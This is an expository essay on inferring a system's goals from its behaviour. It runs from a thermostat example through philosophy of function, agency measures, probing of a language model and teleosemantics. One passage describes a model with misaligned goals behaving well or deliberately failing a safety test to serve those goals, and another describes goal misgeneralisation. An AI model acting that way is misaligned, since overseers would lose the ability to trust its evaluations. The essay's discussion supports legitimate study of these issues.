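# Inferring what a system is trying to achieve from what it does

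## What a system is for, what it computes and what it steers towards

Goal inference is the attempt to work out what a system is trying to achieve by watching what it does. Biologists do it with animals, economists with consumers, and AI researchers with trained models whose workings they can only partly read. But "what it is trying to achieve" can mean several things. Natural selection or a designer may have produced the system for one purpose, its user may have given it an instruction that fits that purpose imperfectly, and its mechanism may respond to a quantity that usually accompanies both. Most of the time these all lead to the same behaviour, and observing that behaviour cannot show which of them explains it. A room thermostat is simple enough to let us distinguish them.

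### A thermostat and a lamp

Suppose someone sets a heating thermostat to 20 °C. Its sensor takes on the temperature of the surrounding air, and the thermostat turns the heating on when the sensor is colder than the setting and off when it is warmer. A lamp placed beside the thermostat then keeps the sensor 3 degrees warmer than the rest of the room. The heating now turns off when the sensor reaches 20 °C, so the room settles at 17 °C. Similarly, the U.S. Department of Energy warns that a lamp or television near an air-conditioning thermostat can make the cooling run longer than necessary, because the thermostat senses the appliance's heat.

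Nothing in the thermostat has broken, yet four descriptions of what it does, which agreed before the lamp arrived, now disagree. Its function is a comfortable room, since that is why manufacturers make thermostats and householders install them. Its stated objective, meaning the goal that a designer, an instruction or the system's own report gives, is 20 °C in the room. Its controlled variable, the quantity that a feedback system keeps near a reference value by acting against disturbances, is the temperature of the sensor, which is still at 20. And the computation is a comparison between one reading and one reference value. Rooms, lamps and comfort do not come into it. (Function and stated objective can part company without any lamp: a householder with a fever may shiver at 20 °C, and the number on the dial was only ever a guess at what would be comfortable.)

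Suppose an observer spends the winter in the house with a good thermometer and a log of when the heating ran, but cannot see the dial and never sees anyone move the lamp or switch it off. Let *r* be the room's temperature, *s* the sensor's and *l* the warmth the lamp adds, so that *s* = *r* + *l*. While *l* stays at 3, "the device holds the sensor at 20" and "the device holds the room at 17" predict the same switching. *Control All Around Us*, a University of Illinois lecture slide on the thermostat, lists doors opening and closing, changes in the weather and the number of people in the house as the usual disturbances, but none of them would distinguish the two hypotheses. This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that no amount of such data could single out one hypothesis.

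Suppose the lamp is taken away, so that *l* is 0, or moved closer, so that *l* rises to 5. A device that holds its sensor at 20 will let the room warm to 20 in the first case and cool to 15 in the second, while a device that holds the room at 17 will keep it there in both. Either change is a discriminating test, a situation in which rival hypotheses about a goal predict different actions. The conditions the observer saw over the winter were varied, but they included no such test.

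Each of the four descriptions also calls for its own kind of evidence:

| Notion | In the example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Function | A comfortable room | Why people make and install thermostats |
| Stated objective | 20 °C in the room | The dial, or a question to the householder |
| Controlled variable | The sensor's temperature | Moving the lamp and watching the room |
| Computation | Comparing a reading with a reference | Opening the case and tracing the circuit |

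### Function as history and function as causal role

The thermostat's function is easy to state because people designed it. Hearts and kidneys had no designer, and philosophers of biology have long disagreed about what gives them functions. In 1973 Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there (as worded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology*, 1996). A heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps to explain why animals have hearts. In *Functions* (1993), Godfrey-Smith judged that Wright's article had decisively re-oriented the debate and that much of the later literature had in effect refined its idea.

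*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) offers one such refinement, which spells out the history. On Millikan's definition, an effect is an item's "proper function", roughly, in either of two cases. The item may be a copy of earlier items and exist because they had that effect. Ancestral hearts, for example, pumped blood, which helped to spread the genes that build hearts. Or the item may be made by another device that has the same proper function and normally fulfils it by making items of this kind. Millikan applies the definition to organs, instincts, learned behaviour, words and artifacts.

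Because a thing's past fixes its function, it can have a function it cannot perform. Millikan's examples are a diseased heart that cannot pump and a defective can opener that cannot open a can. She accepts an odd consequence of this definition. If a cosmic accident produced a molecule-for-molecule double of a living person, the double's heart would have no function, because it would have no history. Millikan compares the case to fool's gold. She thinks intricate, useful-looking organisation is a perfectly reliable sign of purpose in the actual world, but it does not give a thing a purpose, just as red litmus paper indicates acid without making anything acidic.

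Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, had instead defined function without reference to history. On his account, an analysis explains a capacity of a whole system by the simpler capacities of its parts and the way they are organised. A part's function is whichever of its capacities the explanation relies on. A worker on an assembly line can do many things, but the worker's function on the line is the one that helps explain how the line makes its product. A function in this sense is always relative to an analysis. The heart functions as a pump relative to an explanation of how the circulatory system carries food and oxygen.

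Cummins's account of function faces two objections. The first, from Millikan, is that clouds would arguably have the function of making rain, relative to an analysis of the water cycle, although clouds are not for anything. Cummins replies in part that an analysis is worth giving only to the degree that the parts are simpler than the whole and different in kind from it, and that their organisation contributes substantially to the explanation. This makes function a matter of degree, which Cummins concedes may disappoint philosophers. The second objection concerns breakdown. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the account implies that a heart that cannot circulate enough blood because of a hole in its septum lacks the function of doing so, rather than failing at it. Cummins accepts this consequence, but it is unacceptable to anyone who wants to say that a system is doing something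 other than what it is for.

The lamp has a different function under each of the two accounts. In an explanation of why the room stays at 17 °C, it functions as a 3-degree offset, and an engineer's diagram of the system would have to include it. But nobody put the lamp there to do that, and going by its history, its function is to give light.

Many theorists hold that biology needs both notions, one to explain why a trait is present and the other to explain how it contributes to what the organism can do. Ron Amundson and George Lauder argued in 1994 that palaeontologists generally cannot recover the selection pressures on extinct animals and so must work from the causal roles of fossil parts. An observer who has only behaviour to go on is in much the same position, because behaviour and mechanism are direct evidence of what a part does now, while working out what it was for takes a further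 inference. Cummins noted that real and intended functions can also diverge in machines, and named complex computers among the likely cases.

Describing that divergence requires two terms. The *function* of a trait or device is the effect for which selection kept it or a designer made it, whether or not anything inside represents that effect. A system's *internal goal* is whatever its own workings steer towards. The thermostat's function is to keep the room comfortable, and its internal goal, in a very thin sense of "goal", is to keep its sensor at 20 °C.

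### Marr's three levels

The word "computation" is also ambiguous, because people use it both for what a device works out and for how the device does it. The vision scientist David Marr separated these meanings in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision* (1982). He argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires describing it at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register.

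The top level, which Marr called computational theory, concerns what the device does and why. A cash register adds. It adds, rather than multiplies, because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. Those conditions together define addition. At the middle level are a representation and an algorithm, for instance Arabic numerals and the schoolroom procedure of adding the rightmost digits and carrying. The bottom level is the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register's wires and transistors. (The number three is not sacred. Marr, in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, an MIT working paper, had listed four levels, with two where the later scheme has only hardware.)

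A thermostat fits the scheme. Dubberly Design Office's *Systems Theory in Design* (2020) illustrates a mechanical version, in which a coil made of two metals contracts as the room cools, bends towards a contact screw and closes the heating circuit. As the room warms, the coil expands and breaks the circuit. The bend of the coil represents the temperature, and the algorithm is a single rule that turns the heating on below the set temperature and off above it. A Honeywell dial thermostat from 1953 and a Nest from 2014 share almost no hardware but perform the same task.

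The top level covers both *what* a system computes and *why*, and for goal inference it matters that the *what* can stay the same when the *why* no longer holds. Comparing the sensor with a reference is a sensible way to heat a room because the sensor is ordinarily as warm as the room. When the lamp warms the sensor, the system still makes the same comparison, but that reason no longer holds. Marr describes a similar case in the housefly, whose visual system steers it towards any small patch of a certain angular size that moves against the background. The parameters produce a successful interception if the patch is another fly a few inches away. The fly therefore wastes some energy on falling leaves, and would waste some on a distant elephant.

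Marr also thought the levels were only loosely coupled, because many algorithms can carry out the same computation and many devices can run the same algorithm. Correct performance looks the same whichever algorithm produces it, so it reveals little about which algorithm a system uses. Errors are more informative because, as Marr observed, different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of critical information. Evidence of this kind led him and Tomaso Poggio to give up their first theory of how the brain matches the images from the two eyes, though they kept their account of what the matching was for.

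### States, actions, policies and rewards

A thermostat applies one rule to one number, but animals, people and AI agents make sequences of choices in which an early step changes what is possible later. The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, which has four main parts. The *state* is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the present state, the earlier past makes no difference to what happens next. The *actions* are what the agent can do. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action. The *reward function* assigns a value, positive or negative, to each state or action.

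Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, a study of how people infer goals from movements, use golf as an example. The state consists of the hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and shot. The outcome is uncertain, more so for difficult shots, and every shot costs 1. Their own experiments use mazes, where at each step an agent can stay put or move in one of eight directions unless an obstacle blocks the way. Staying put or taking a straight step costs 1, and a diagonal step costs √2, until the agent reaches its goal. Moving the goal to a different corner changes the reward function, so a statement about what an agent wants can be expressed as a reward function and used in calculations.

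A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A record of behaviour covers only the states the agent visited. For example, the thermostat's policy specifies what it will do when the lamp is off, which the observer's log doesn't include.

Many tasks have no natural end, and for these the agent's total reward needs a *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. A reward that arrives *n* steps from now is multiplied by γⁿ, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. For example, a heating controller might be able to spend 1 on fuel now to have a warm house eight steps later. If the warmth is worth 5 and γ is 0.9, its present value is about 2.15 and preheating is worthwhile. Preheating is not worthwhile if γ is 0.8, which lowers the present value to about 0.84, or if γ is 0.9 but the warmth is worth only 2. An observer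 who sees a cold house in the morning cannot tell from that alone whether the controller puts little value on warmth or little value on the future.

"Reward" has two meanings, and confusing them causes trouble. In reinforcement learning, engineers train an agent by scoring its behaviour, and the learning process strengthens whatever preceded high scores and weakens whatever preceded low ones. That score is the training signal, which is what "reward" usually means on its own. But an observer may also write down a reward function to model an agent's goals, and that function is a hypothesis about the agent.

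Suppose engineers train heating software, and its score at each moment is the negative of the gap between 20 °C and the reading of a wall thermometer. The function is comfort, the stated objective is a room at 20 °C, and the reward depends on the wall thermometer. These facts do not determine the trained software's internal goal. It may steer by the wall thermometer, or by a second sensor near the window that happened to agree with the first throughout training. If it steers by the second sensor and then competently heats the wrong part of the house, researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Another possibility is that it ignores temperature and follows a daily schedule that suited the weather during training.

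Planning means working out the best policy for a given reward function. Goal inference is the inverse problem of working out the reward function from observed actions. Baker and colleagues call it "ill-posed" because the observations do not determine the answer without strong prior knowledge of what agents want and believe. For an animal, a person or a trained model, we therefore need to ask when function, stated objective, reward and internal goal differ, and what evidence would show that they do. In the house with the lamp, that evidence is easy to get if someone already suspects the lamp.

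## Whether a goal is a fact about a system or an observer's description

A thermostat wants its sensor at 20 °C only in a very thin sense of "want", but some philosophers think that is enough for it to have a goal, provided that treating it as wanting this predicts when it will switch. Others would reply that a bent coil of metal doesn't want anything, however good the predictions are. The dispute affects what an observer should count as evidence. Enough behaviour can establish a goal if a goal is a successful way of predicting behaviour, but the observer may have to look inside the system if a goal is something in there that causes the behaviour.

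### Prediction, cause and outcome

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the predictive view. An observer who takes what he called the intentional stance assumes that a system is a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and works out what such an agent would do. On his view, a system has a goal if this strategy predicts its behavior well. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss three cases from Dennett: a falling stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain its parabolic path, which Newton's laws predict directly. The thermostat is a borderline case because the mechanical description, "start heating if it is colder than the setting", is about as simple as the goal, "keep the temperature near the setting". Their example of a game-playing computer is AlphaGo's policy network, which plays the board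 game Go well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is far shorter.

On Dennett's view, an observer cannot attribute goals arbitrarily, because the patterns that make an attribution work are really there in the behaviour. The view also explains how people can attribute goals to dogs and to each other without knowing anything about neurons.

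Realists hold that a goal must be a state of the system that causes its behavior. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without doing it for that reason. Suppose someone who visits a rich aunt is fond of her and also hopes to inherit. An observer could predict the visit from either motive, but realists think there is a fact about which of them produced it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) links this tradition to the search for goals inside AI models.

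Realism about goals is most persuasive when a system might have a reason to mislead. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, point out that a model with misaligned goals could behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, because doing so served those goals. The description "it wants to help" would then predict every recorded action and still be false. A follower of Dennett can answer that this description would stop predicting the model's behaviour once circumstances changed, so it was never the best predictor overall. But an observer who needs to know the model's goals before that happens would have to examine its internals.

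Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, answered more bluntly that the purpose of a system is what it does. He worked in cybernetics, the study of control in machines, organisms and organisations. In *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), he described a car company that moved spare parts between repair shops so slowly that his car broke down in other ways while he waited. The company may have meant to limit the money tied up in parts, but to the customer it was a system for not supplying them. Quality Digest quotes Beer's rule that a good observer will "impute the purpose of the system from its actions". Similarly, according to the Open University's *Purposeful and purposive behaviour*, a system's purpose in systems thinking is always one that someone attributes to it. Beer therefore agrees with Dennett about the observer's role, but Dennett asks which goal would best predict the behaviour,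 including failed attempts, whereas Beer infers the purpose from the result.

### Failures and side effects

Scott Alexander criticized Beer's dictum that "the purpose of a system is what it does" in 2025 on the blog Astral Codex Ten. If the dictum were true, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, and the purpose of the New York bus system would be to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. The hospital tries to cure as many patients as possible and often fails, and the emissions are a side effect of moving people around. The dictum doesn't allow for a system that fails at its purpose or has effects outside it.

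People disagree partly about how to use the dictum "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID). Engineers use it as advice to check what a component does rather than rely on its documentation. Political critics use it to infer that whoever runs a harmful system wants the harm. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Alexander accepts that specialists can study systems as black boxes, but thinks that in practice the slogan mostly encourages paranoia.

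Aashish Reddy, in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes…*, defends a narrower version of the claim that a system's purpose is what it does. Reddy argues that individuals have goals and systems have purposes. An institution's founders, leaders and staff may all want different things, so it is unclear whose goal would be its purpose. Reddy would infer a system's purpose from its results when its own structure produces them and a different structure would produce others. By this test, rapid innovation is not the purpose of a civil service that rewards caution and slowness, even if its leaders hope for it. Even the best-designed hospital would fail to cure some cancer patients, so those failures are not part of its purpose. robotelvis (2025), in *The Purpose of a System is what it Rewards*, would infer purpose from what a system rewards instead. Emitting exhaust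 fumes would not count as a purpose, since nobody is rewarded for it, but an organisation can reward the wrong thing by mistake.

Alexander's best argument is about how the hospital would respond to proposed changes. It would eventually adopt a cheap and easy way to cure more patients. But if its cure rate were about to reach 70%, it would not accept a plan to bring the rate back to 66% by driving one of its doctors to alcoholism. Leah Libresco Sargeant, a commenter, drew on the Catholic principle of double effect to suggest a similar test for side effects: would the system switch if it could have the good result without the bad one? Alexander liked the test but raised a difficulty. A charity's donors and junior staff might gladly stop paying its chief executive, while the chief executive would not, so it is unclear what "the charity" would do.

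These tests restore the difference between a purpose and a side effect by using what a system would have done in different circumstances, rather than what it did. Asking what the managers foresaw would not be enough. Under the formal definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. This condition excludes effects the agent could not have foreseen, but the managers of a bus company know about the exhaust, so it does not exclude that. The best evidence that they are not aiming at the exhaust is that they would take clean buses at the same price.

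### Formal definitions

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow distinguished two ways of studying an object. A behaviouristic study examines the object's output and how it relates to the input, leaving out the internal structure, while a functional analysis mainly examines that structure. They called behaviour purposeful if one may interpret it as directed towards a goal, such as a torpedo's seeking of its target. This definition gives no way to decide whether such an interpretation is a good one.

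Orseau and colleagues judge whether a system is an agent by comparing two kinds of description. A "device" description maps inputs directly to outputs, while an "agent" description specifies something the system is trying to maximise and derives the outputs from that. The observer gives the two kinds equal prior weight and calculates how probable the observed actions are under each. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is the probability of those actions under the agent description divided by the sum of the two probabilities.

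In experiments by Orseau and colleagues, a triangle moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. An observer judges whether it is a device, which reacts only to its last move and the cell in front of it, or an agent, which heads for one of the balloons with occasional errors. Suppose the triangle is already moving right and crosses ten empty cells on its way to the red balloon, and none of those moves would have brought it closer to any other balloon. The agent description gives the ten moves a probability of about 1/44, which is the 1/4 chance that the goal is red multiplied by 1/11, the average over all possible error rates. The device description gives them 1/286, the average over every habit the triangle might have had in that situation. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore about 87%. If the observer had allowed for 100 possible goals instead of four, it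 would have been about 21%. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer, and they subtitled their paper "a relative definition of agency".

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that an agent is roughly a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Suppose someone rewires a house so that the thermostat's heating signal turns on an air conditioner. The thermostat will keep sending the signal while its sensor is cold, and the room will get colder. By this test, the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat and the householder together are, because the householder will eventually call an electrician.

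Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure a degree, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It is the improvement in an observer's predictions from assuming that the system is pursuing a particular goal, compared with guessing at random. A system may pursue a goal badly, so the observer considers every level of competence. At each level the observer assumes the most random behaviour that would achieve it, to avoid building in anything else. For a single choice between *n* options, the measure is

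MEG = maxᵦ E[ln *p*ᵦ(*a* | *s*)] − ln(1/*n*)

Here *p*ᵦ(*a* | *s*) is the probability that a goal-seeker of competence β would take action *a* in situation *s*, and E is the average over what the system actually does. The observer uses the β that best predicts the system's actions.

MacDermott and colleagues consider a mouse that has cheese either to its left or to its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model of a cheese-seeking mouse also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, so the average log-probability it gives the mouse's moves is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing scores ln ½, or about −0.69. The mouse's MEG for cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score 0.

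Doubling the value of the cheese does not change the score, and a system always scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect. A mouse that avoided the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, because the score reflects how unlikely the mouse's success or failure is to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. MEG would not help the observer in the house with the lamp, because "sensor at 20" and "room at 17" rank every outcome identically, and so get the same score, as long as the lamp adds a constant 3 degrees.

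### Looking for the goal inside

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections to MEG involve odd cases, such as a stone that craves cheese but cannot move, and they grant that MEG may handle these by giving a zero score to goals a system cannot affect. Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Each distinction needs its own test, and someone can always draw a finer distinction. If there is a second mouse and each mouse's best move depends on the other's, the observer also needs game theory, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

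In their view, a score describes how well a system fits the model an observer uses to study it, not an underlying property of the system. This seems right, but the score is still a fact rather than a matter of opinion, just as whether a key fits a lock is a fact about the two together. An observer is free to choose which goals to compare, but once they have specified a goal and a causal model, the mouse's behaviour determines the score.

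Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that goals can be found inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that this is because very different weights can implement the same goal. But sorting points into two groups is a poor proxy for having a goal, and a network's activations, the numbers it computes while running, may hold information that a classifier cannot extract from raw weights.

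Arghal and colleagues examined activations in GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, which they asked to move through grids one step at a time towards a goal square. They gave the model the whole grid as text. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes. The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which is evidence against the model simply following a habit such as moving right.

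When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the door was removed, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. The description "it wants to reach the goal square" therefore predicts most but not all of the model's behaviour.

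Arghal and colleagues then trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The better type of probe classified about 70% of squares correctly, and its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were off by less than two steps on average. The researchers worked out the optimal moves on these reconstructed maps and found that, on average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the map had been accurate. Those mistakes may come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

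A realist should be cautious about this result. Across grid sizes, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map, but about 87% were optimal on the real grid, so the reconstructed map predicted the moves slightly worse than the real grid did. Accuracy rose when Arghal and colleagues allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, but more candidates also give a move more chances to count as optimal. Most importantly, replacing the model's activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere changed its behaviour only when they did it in all layers at once. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect. Realists require an internal state that causes the behaviour, and so far the probes have only found one that correlates with it.

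### When an observer may read a model into a regulator

In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the proof covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. Researchers have also built many artificial creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model of the world.

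Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem. An observer first chooses a "good set", the combined states of regulator and environment that count as success. The regulator is good if some non-empty part of that set is closed, meaning that the pair never leaves it once inside. The observer can then interpret each internal state of the regulator as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in the closed part. These beliefs change with each action and sensor reading as a consistent reasoner's would, though the reasoner may forget things, and they always imply that the goal is being met. Conversely, a system that an observer can interpret in this way is a good regulator.

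For example, a thermostat might warm the room by one degree per step when on and let it cool by one degree per step when off. It switches off at 21 °C and on at 19 °C. Once the cycle is running, the thermostat is on only when the room is at 19 or 20 °C, and off only at 20 or 21 °C. An observer can therefore read "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 °C.

If a lamp makes the sensor read 3 degrees too high, the room will cycle between 16 and 18 °C. One observer may say the thermostat wants the room at 19 to 21 °C and wrongly believes it is. Another may say it wants the room at 16 to 18 °C and correctly believes it is. Virgo and colleagues allow both interpretations, because the environment the regulator "believes in" need not be the real one. To the extent that it makes sense to ask which is correct, they think the question is about something outside the system, such as its designer's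 intention.

The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one internal state. The belief an observer attributes to it therefore never changes, and Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial. An observer can interpret any good regulator as having a model, but must still judge whether that model is worth having. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the regulator itself contains a representation, as a realist might hope.

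### Two mechanisms with the same behaviour

Imagine two programs that steer a robot through mazes. One, the planner, stores the position of the exit and calculates a route to it. The other, the table, only looks up moves that its makers recorded by running the planner from every position in every maze. For Beer, the programs have the same purpose because both get the robot out. Dennett would attribute the same goal to both. Orseau and colleagues' comparison and MEG would give them identical scores, since both methods take only behaviour as input. A realist would say that only the planner has a goal, even though the table was made by recording the planner's moves.

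If someone reverses the robot's controls, so that "left" moves it right, and tells both programs, a planner that can take this into account will still reach the exit, while the table will send the robot into walls. Kenton and colleagues' test therefore separates the two programs, but only because they behave differently once the controls are reversed. When two systems have only behaved alike so far, all three positions give an observer reason to look for a test that could tell them apart, such as disturbing the quantity that each seems to control.

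The positions conflict only if the table also has entries for reversed controls and for every other change in the robot's surroundings. Dennett can then say there is nothing more to know about what either program wants. But the programs still respond differently to internal changes. Changing the stored exit position redirects the planner in every maze, whereas the table has to be rewritten entry by entry. Anyone who plans to repair or retrain a system therefore needs the realist's distinction, even though it isn't needed to predict an intact one.

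A lookup table of moves is impossible to build for a grid of any interesting size. A 15 × 15 grid of wall and floor squares has more than 10⁶⁷ possible layouts. Reliable success across a large random sample of them is therefore strong evidence that a system computes its moves in some compact way. It is much weaker evidence about what the computation aims at, since many different reward functions can fit even a complete policy.

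## Evolved function and the cue an animal responds to

A frog flicks out its tongue at almost anything small, dark and moving that passes in front of it. In a pond this feeds the frog, but in a laboratory the frog will also swallow lead pellets. Behaviour alone did not settle what a maze-running program was aiming at. A frog also has a history of natural selection, and philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether that history settles what the frog is aiming at.

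The frog might be trying to catch flies, food, or just small dark moving things. The description we choose determines which of its snaps count as mistakes. If the signal from the frog's visual system means "fly", it is false when a pellet triggers it, but if it means "small dark moving thing", it is correct even though the pellet isn't food.

### The indeterminacy argument

The argument that selection does not settle the matter has three premises and a conclusion:

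1. Frogs snap as they do because snapping fed their ancestors, and better-fed frogs left more offspring.
2. In the ancestors' habitat, small dark moving things were nearly always flies, and therefore food.
3. Where flies, food and small dark moving things coincide, a tendency to snap at any one of them catches the same meals as a tendency to snap at another, so selection favours all three tendencies alike.
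4. The history of selection therefore does not settle which of the three the frog is after.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this argument famous. In *Against Darwinism*, he grants for the sake of argument that fly-catching is an adaptation, but objects to the step from "selection favoured frogs that catch flies" to "selection favoured them *for* catching flies". If all the flies are black specks and all the black specks are flies, a process that favours fly-catchers also favours speck-catchers. The word "for" adds a claim about what would have happened if some specks had not been flies, for instance in a pond where most of them were pellets.

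Fodor then asks what could make such a claim true. Suppose Granny breeds zinnias for market, and the ones that sell best also happen to have the most elaborate roots. She is selecting for price and not for roots, because she has price in mind and would keep different plants if buyers' tastes changed. Natural selection has no intentions, so Fodor thinks the only alternative is general laws about which traits raise fitness, and he denies that there are any.

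The second premise is a simplification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that Fodor unrealistically assumes that flies and small dark moving things always coincide. But dropping the assumption helps less than one might expect, because even with some inedible specks around, selection could favour frogs that tell them from flies only if some frogs had that ability.

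### Selection of a trait and selection for it

In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008), the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober says he thinks Fodor has overlooked a simple point about causes. There is selection *of* a trait when the individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, and selection *for* a trait when having it causes them to survive and reproduce better.

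Suppose someone pours marbles into a sieve with round holes. The round marbles are all red, and the square ones are other colours. Only red marbles fall through, but they fall through because they are round, so there is selection of red marbles and selection for roundness. A round green marble would have fallen through too. The shape of the holes makes that true, regardless of anyone's intentions. Fodor accepts this about the sieve, and Sober asks why mechanisms in nature could not also determine which trait is selected for.

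Biologists can also test claims about what a trait was selected for. In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010), Sober suggests muffling the heart's noise while it keeps pumping, or stopping the pumping while the noise continues, and seeing which change harms the animal. Where two genes always occur together, geneticists can knock out one, then the other, then both. Fodor and his co-author Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini agree that a drinker can find out whether the whisky or the ice causes tipsiness by trying each alone. Sober replies that "selection for" refers to a causal relation, so anyone who accepts this method for whisky must also accept it for hearts.

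He also disputes the claim that there are no laws. Ronald Fisher's model of the sex ratio implies that if mating is random, sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, and males outnumber females, selection will favor producing daughters. This claim is general, and it supports conclusions about what would have happened in other circumstances.

Sober's distinction refutes the general claim that selection cannot separate traits that always occur together. It probably also rules out "fly", in the zoologist's sense, as what the frog is after, since a beetle of the same size and food value would have served just as well. But it does not settle whether the frog is after food or small dark moving things. An earlier version of the encyclopedia's entry explains why. A heart's thump is a by-product, but detecting specks and swallowing food both helped ancestral frogs succeed, since they got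 the food by detecting the specks.

The philosopher Karen Neander gave a parallel case. A gene in an antelope population alters the animals' haemoglobin, which increases their oxygen uptake. This lets them climb to richer summer pasture, which improves their health and leaves them with more offspring. There was selection for every step in this chain. The question "What is the altered haemoglobin for?" has several correct answers, and so does the same question about the frog's detector.

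### The user of the signal and its detector

Ruth Millikan, whose historical definition of function already covers organs and instincts, chooses among the steps by asking what the signal's user needs. Vervet monkeys, an example David Papineau uses in *Teleosemantics*, have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys that hear these calls run into trees, look up or look down, respectively. Millikan calls the monkey that gives the alarm the producer and the monkey that reacts the consumer. On this kind of theory, a call means whatever must be true for the consumer's reaction to be useful. Running into a tree is useful when there is a leopard, so the call that prompts it means that there is a leopard.

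In a frog, the visual system produces the signal and the prey-catching system consumes it. Snapping helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so on Millikan's theory the signal means "frog food", and a frog that snaps at a pellet is acting on a false signal. The theory thus gives a definite answer about what the signal means and a natural account of error. It also allows for a signal that was often wrong, as long as it was right often enough to feed the frogs.

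The difficulty is that a successful snap needed more than food. It also needed oxygen, gravity, an uninfected fly and no crow nearby. Millikan's defenders can set aside oxygen and gravity, which are present whether or not the signal is. Millikan replies that the signal could mean "uninfected food" only if the frog's eyes were sensitive to something that carried information about infection, and they are not. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the signal's meaning depend partly on what the frog's eyes can detect, and they cannot detect food value either. Millikan can answer that a dark speck at least carries information about food.

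Paul Pietroski raises a different objection to Millikan's theory with an invented creature, the kimu. Kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that red things trigger and that they enjoy. These kimu climb a hill every morning to see something red, such as the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Millikan's theory implies that the brain state means "no snorf here" and that kimu do not represent red at all. Pietroski proposes a behavioural test. If someone plants a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu will eagerly join them. Millikan accepts the implication. She distinguishes the property that a state represents from the property that causes it, and asks how else a tortoise could think there is food ahead, since it cannot see nutritiousness.

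Neander argues that a visual system can have the function of responding to something only if that thing could cause it to respond. The frog's visual system has never been sensitive to food value, so selection cannot have favoured it for being so. It is sensitive to small, dark, moving things, and on her theory that is what its signal means. By the same reasoning, the kimu represent red.

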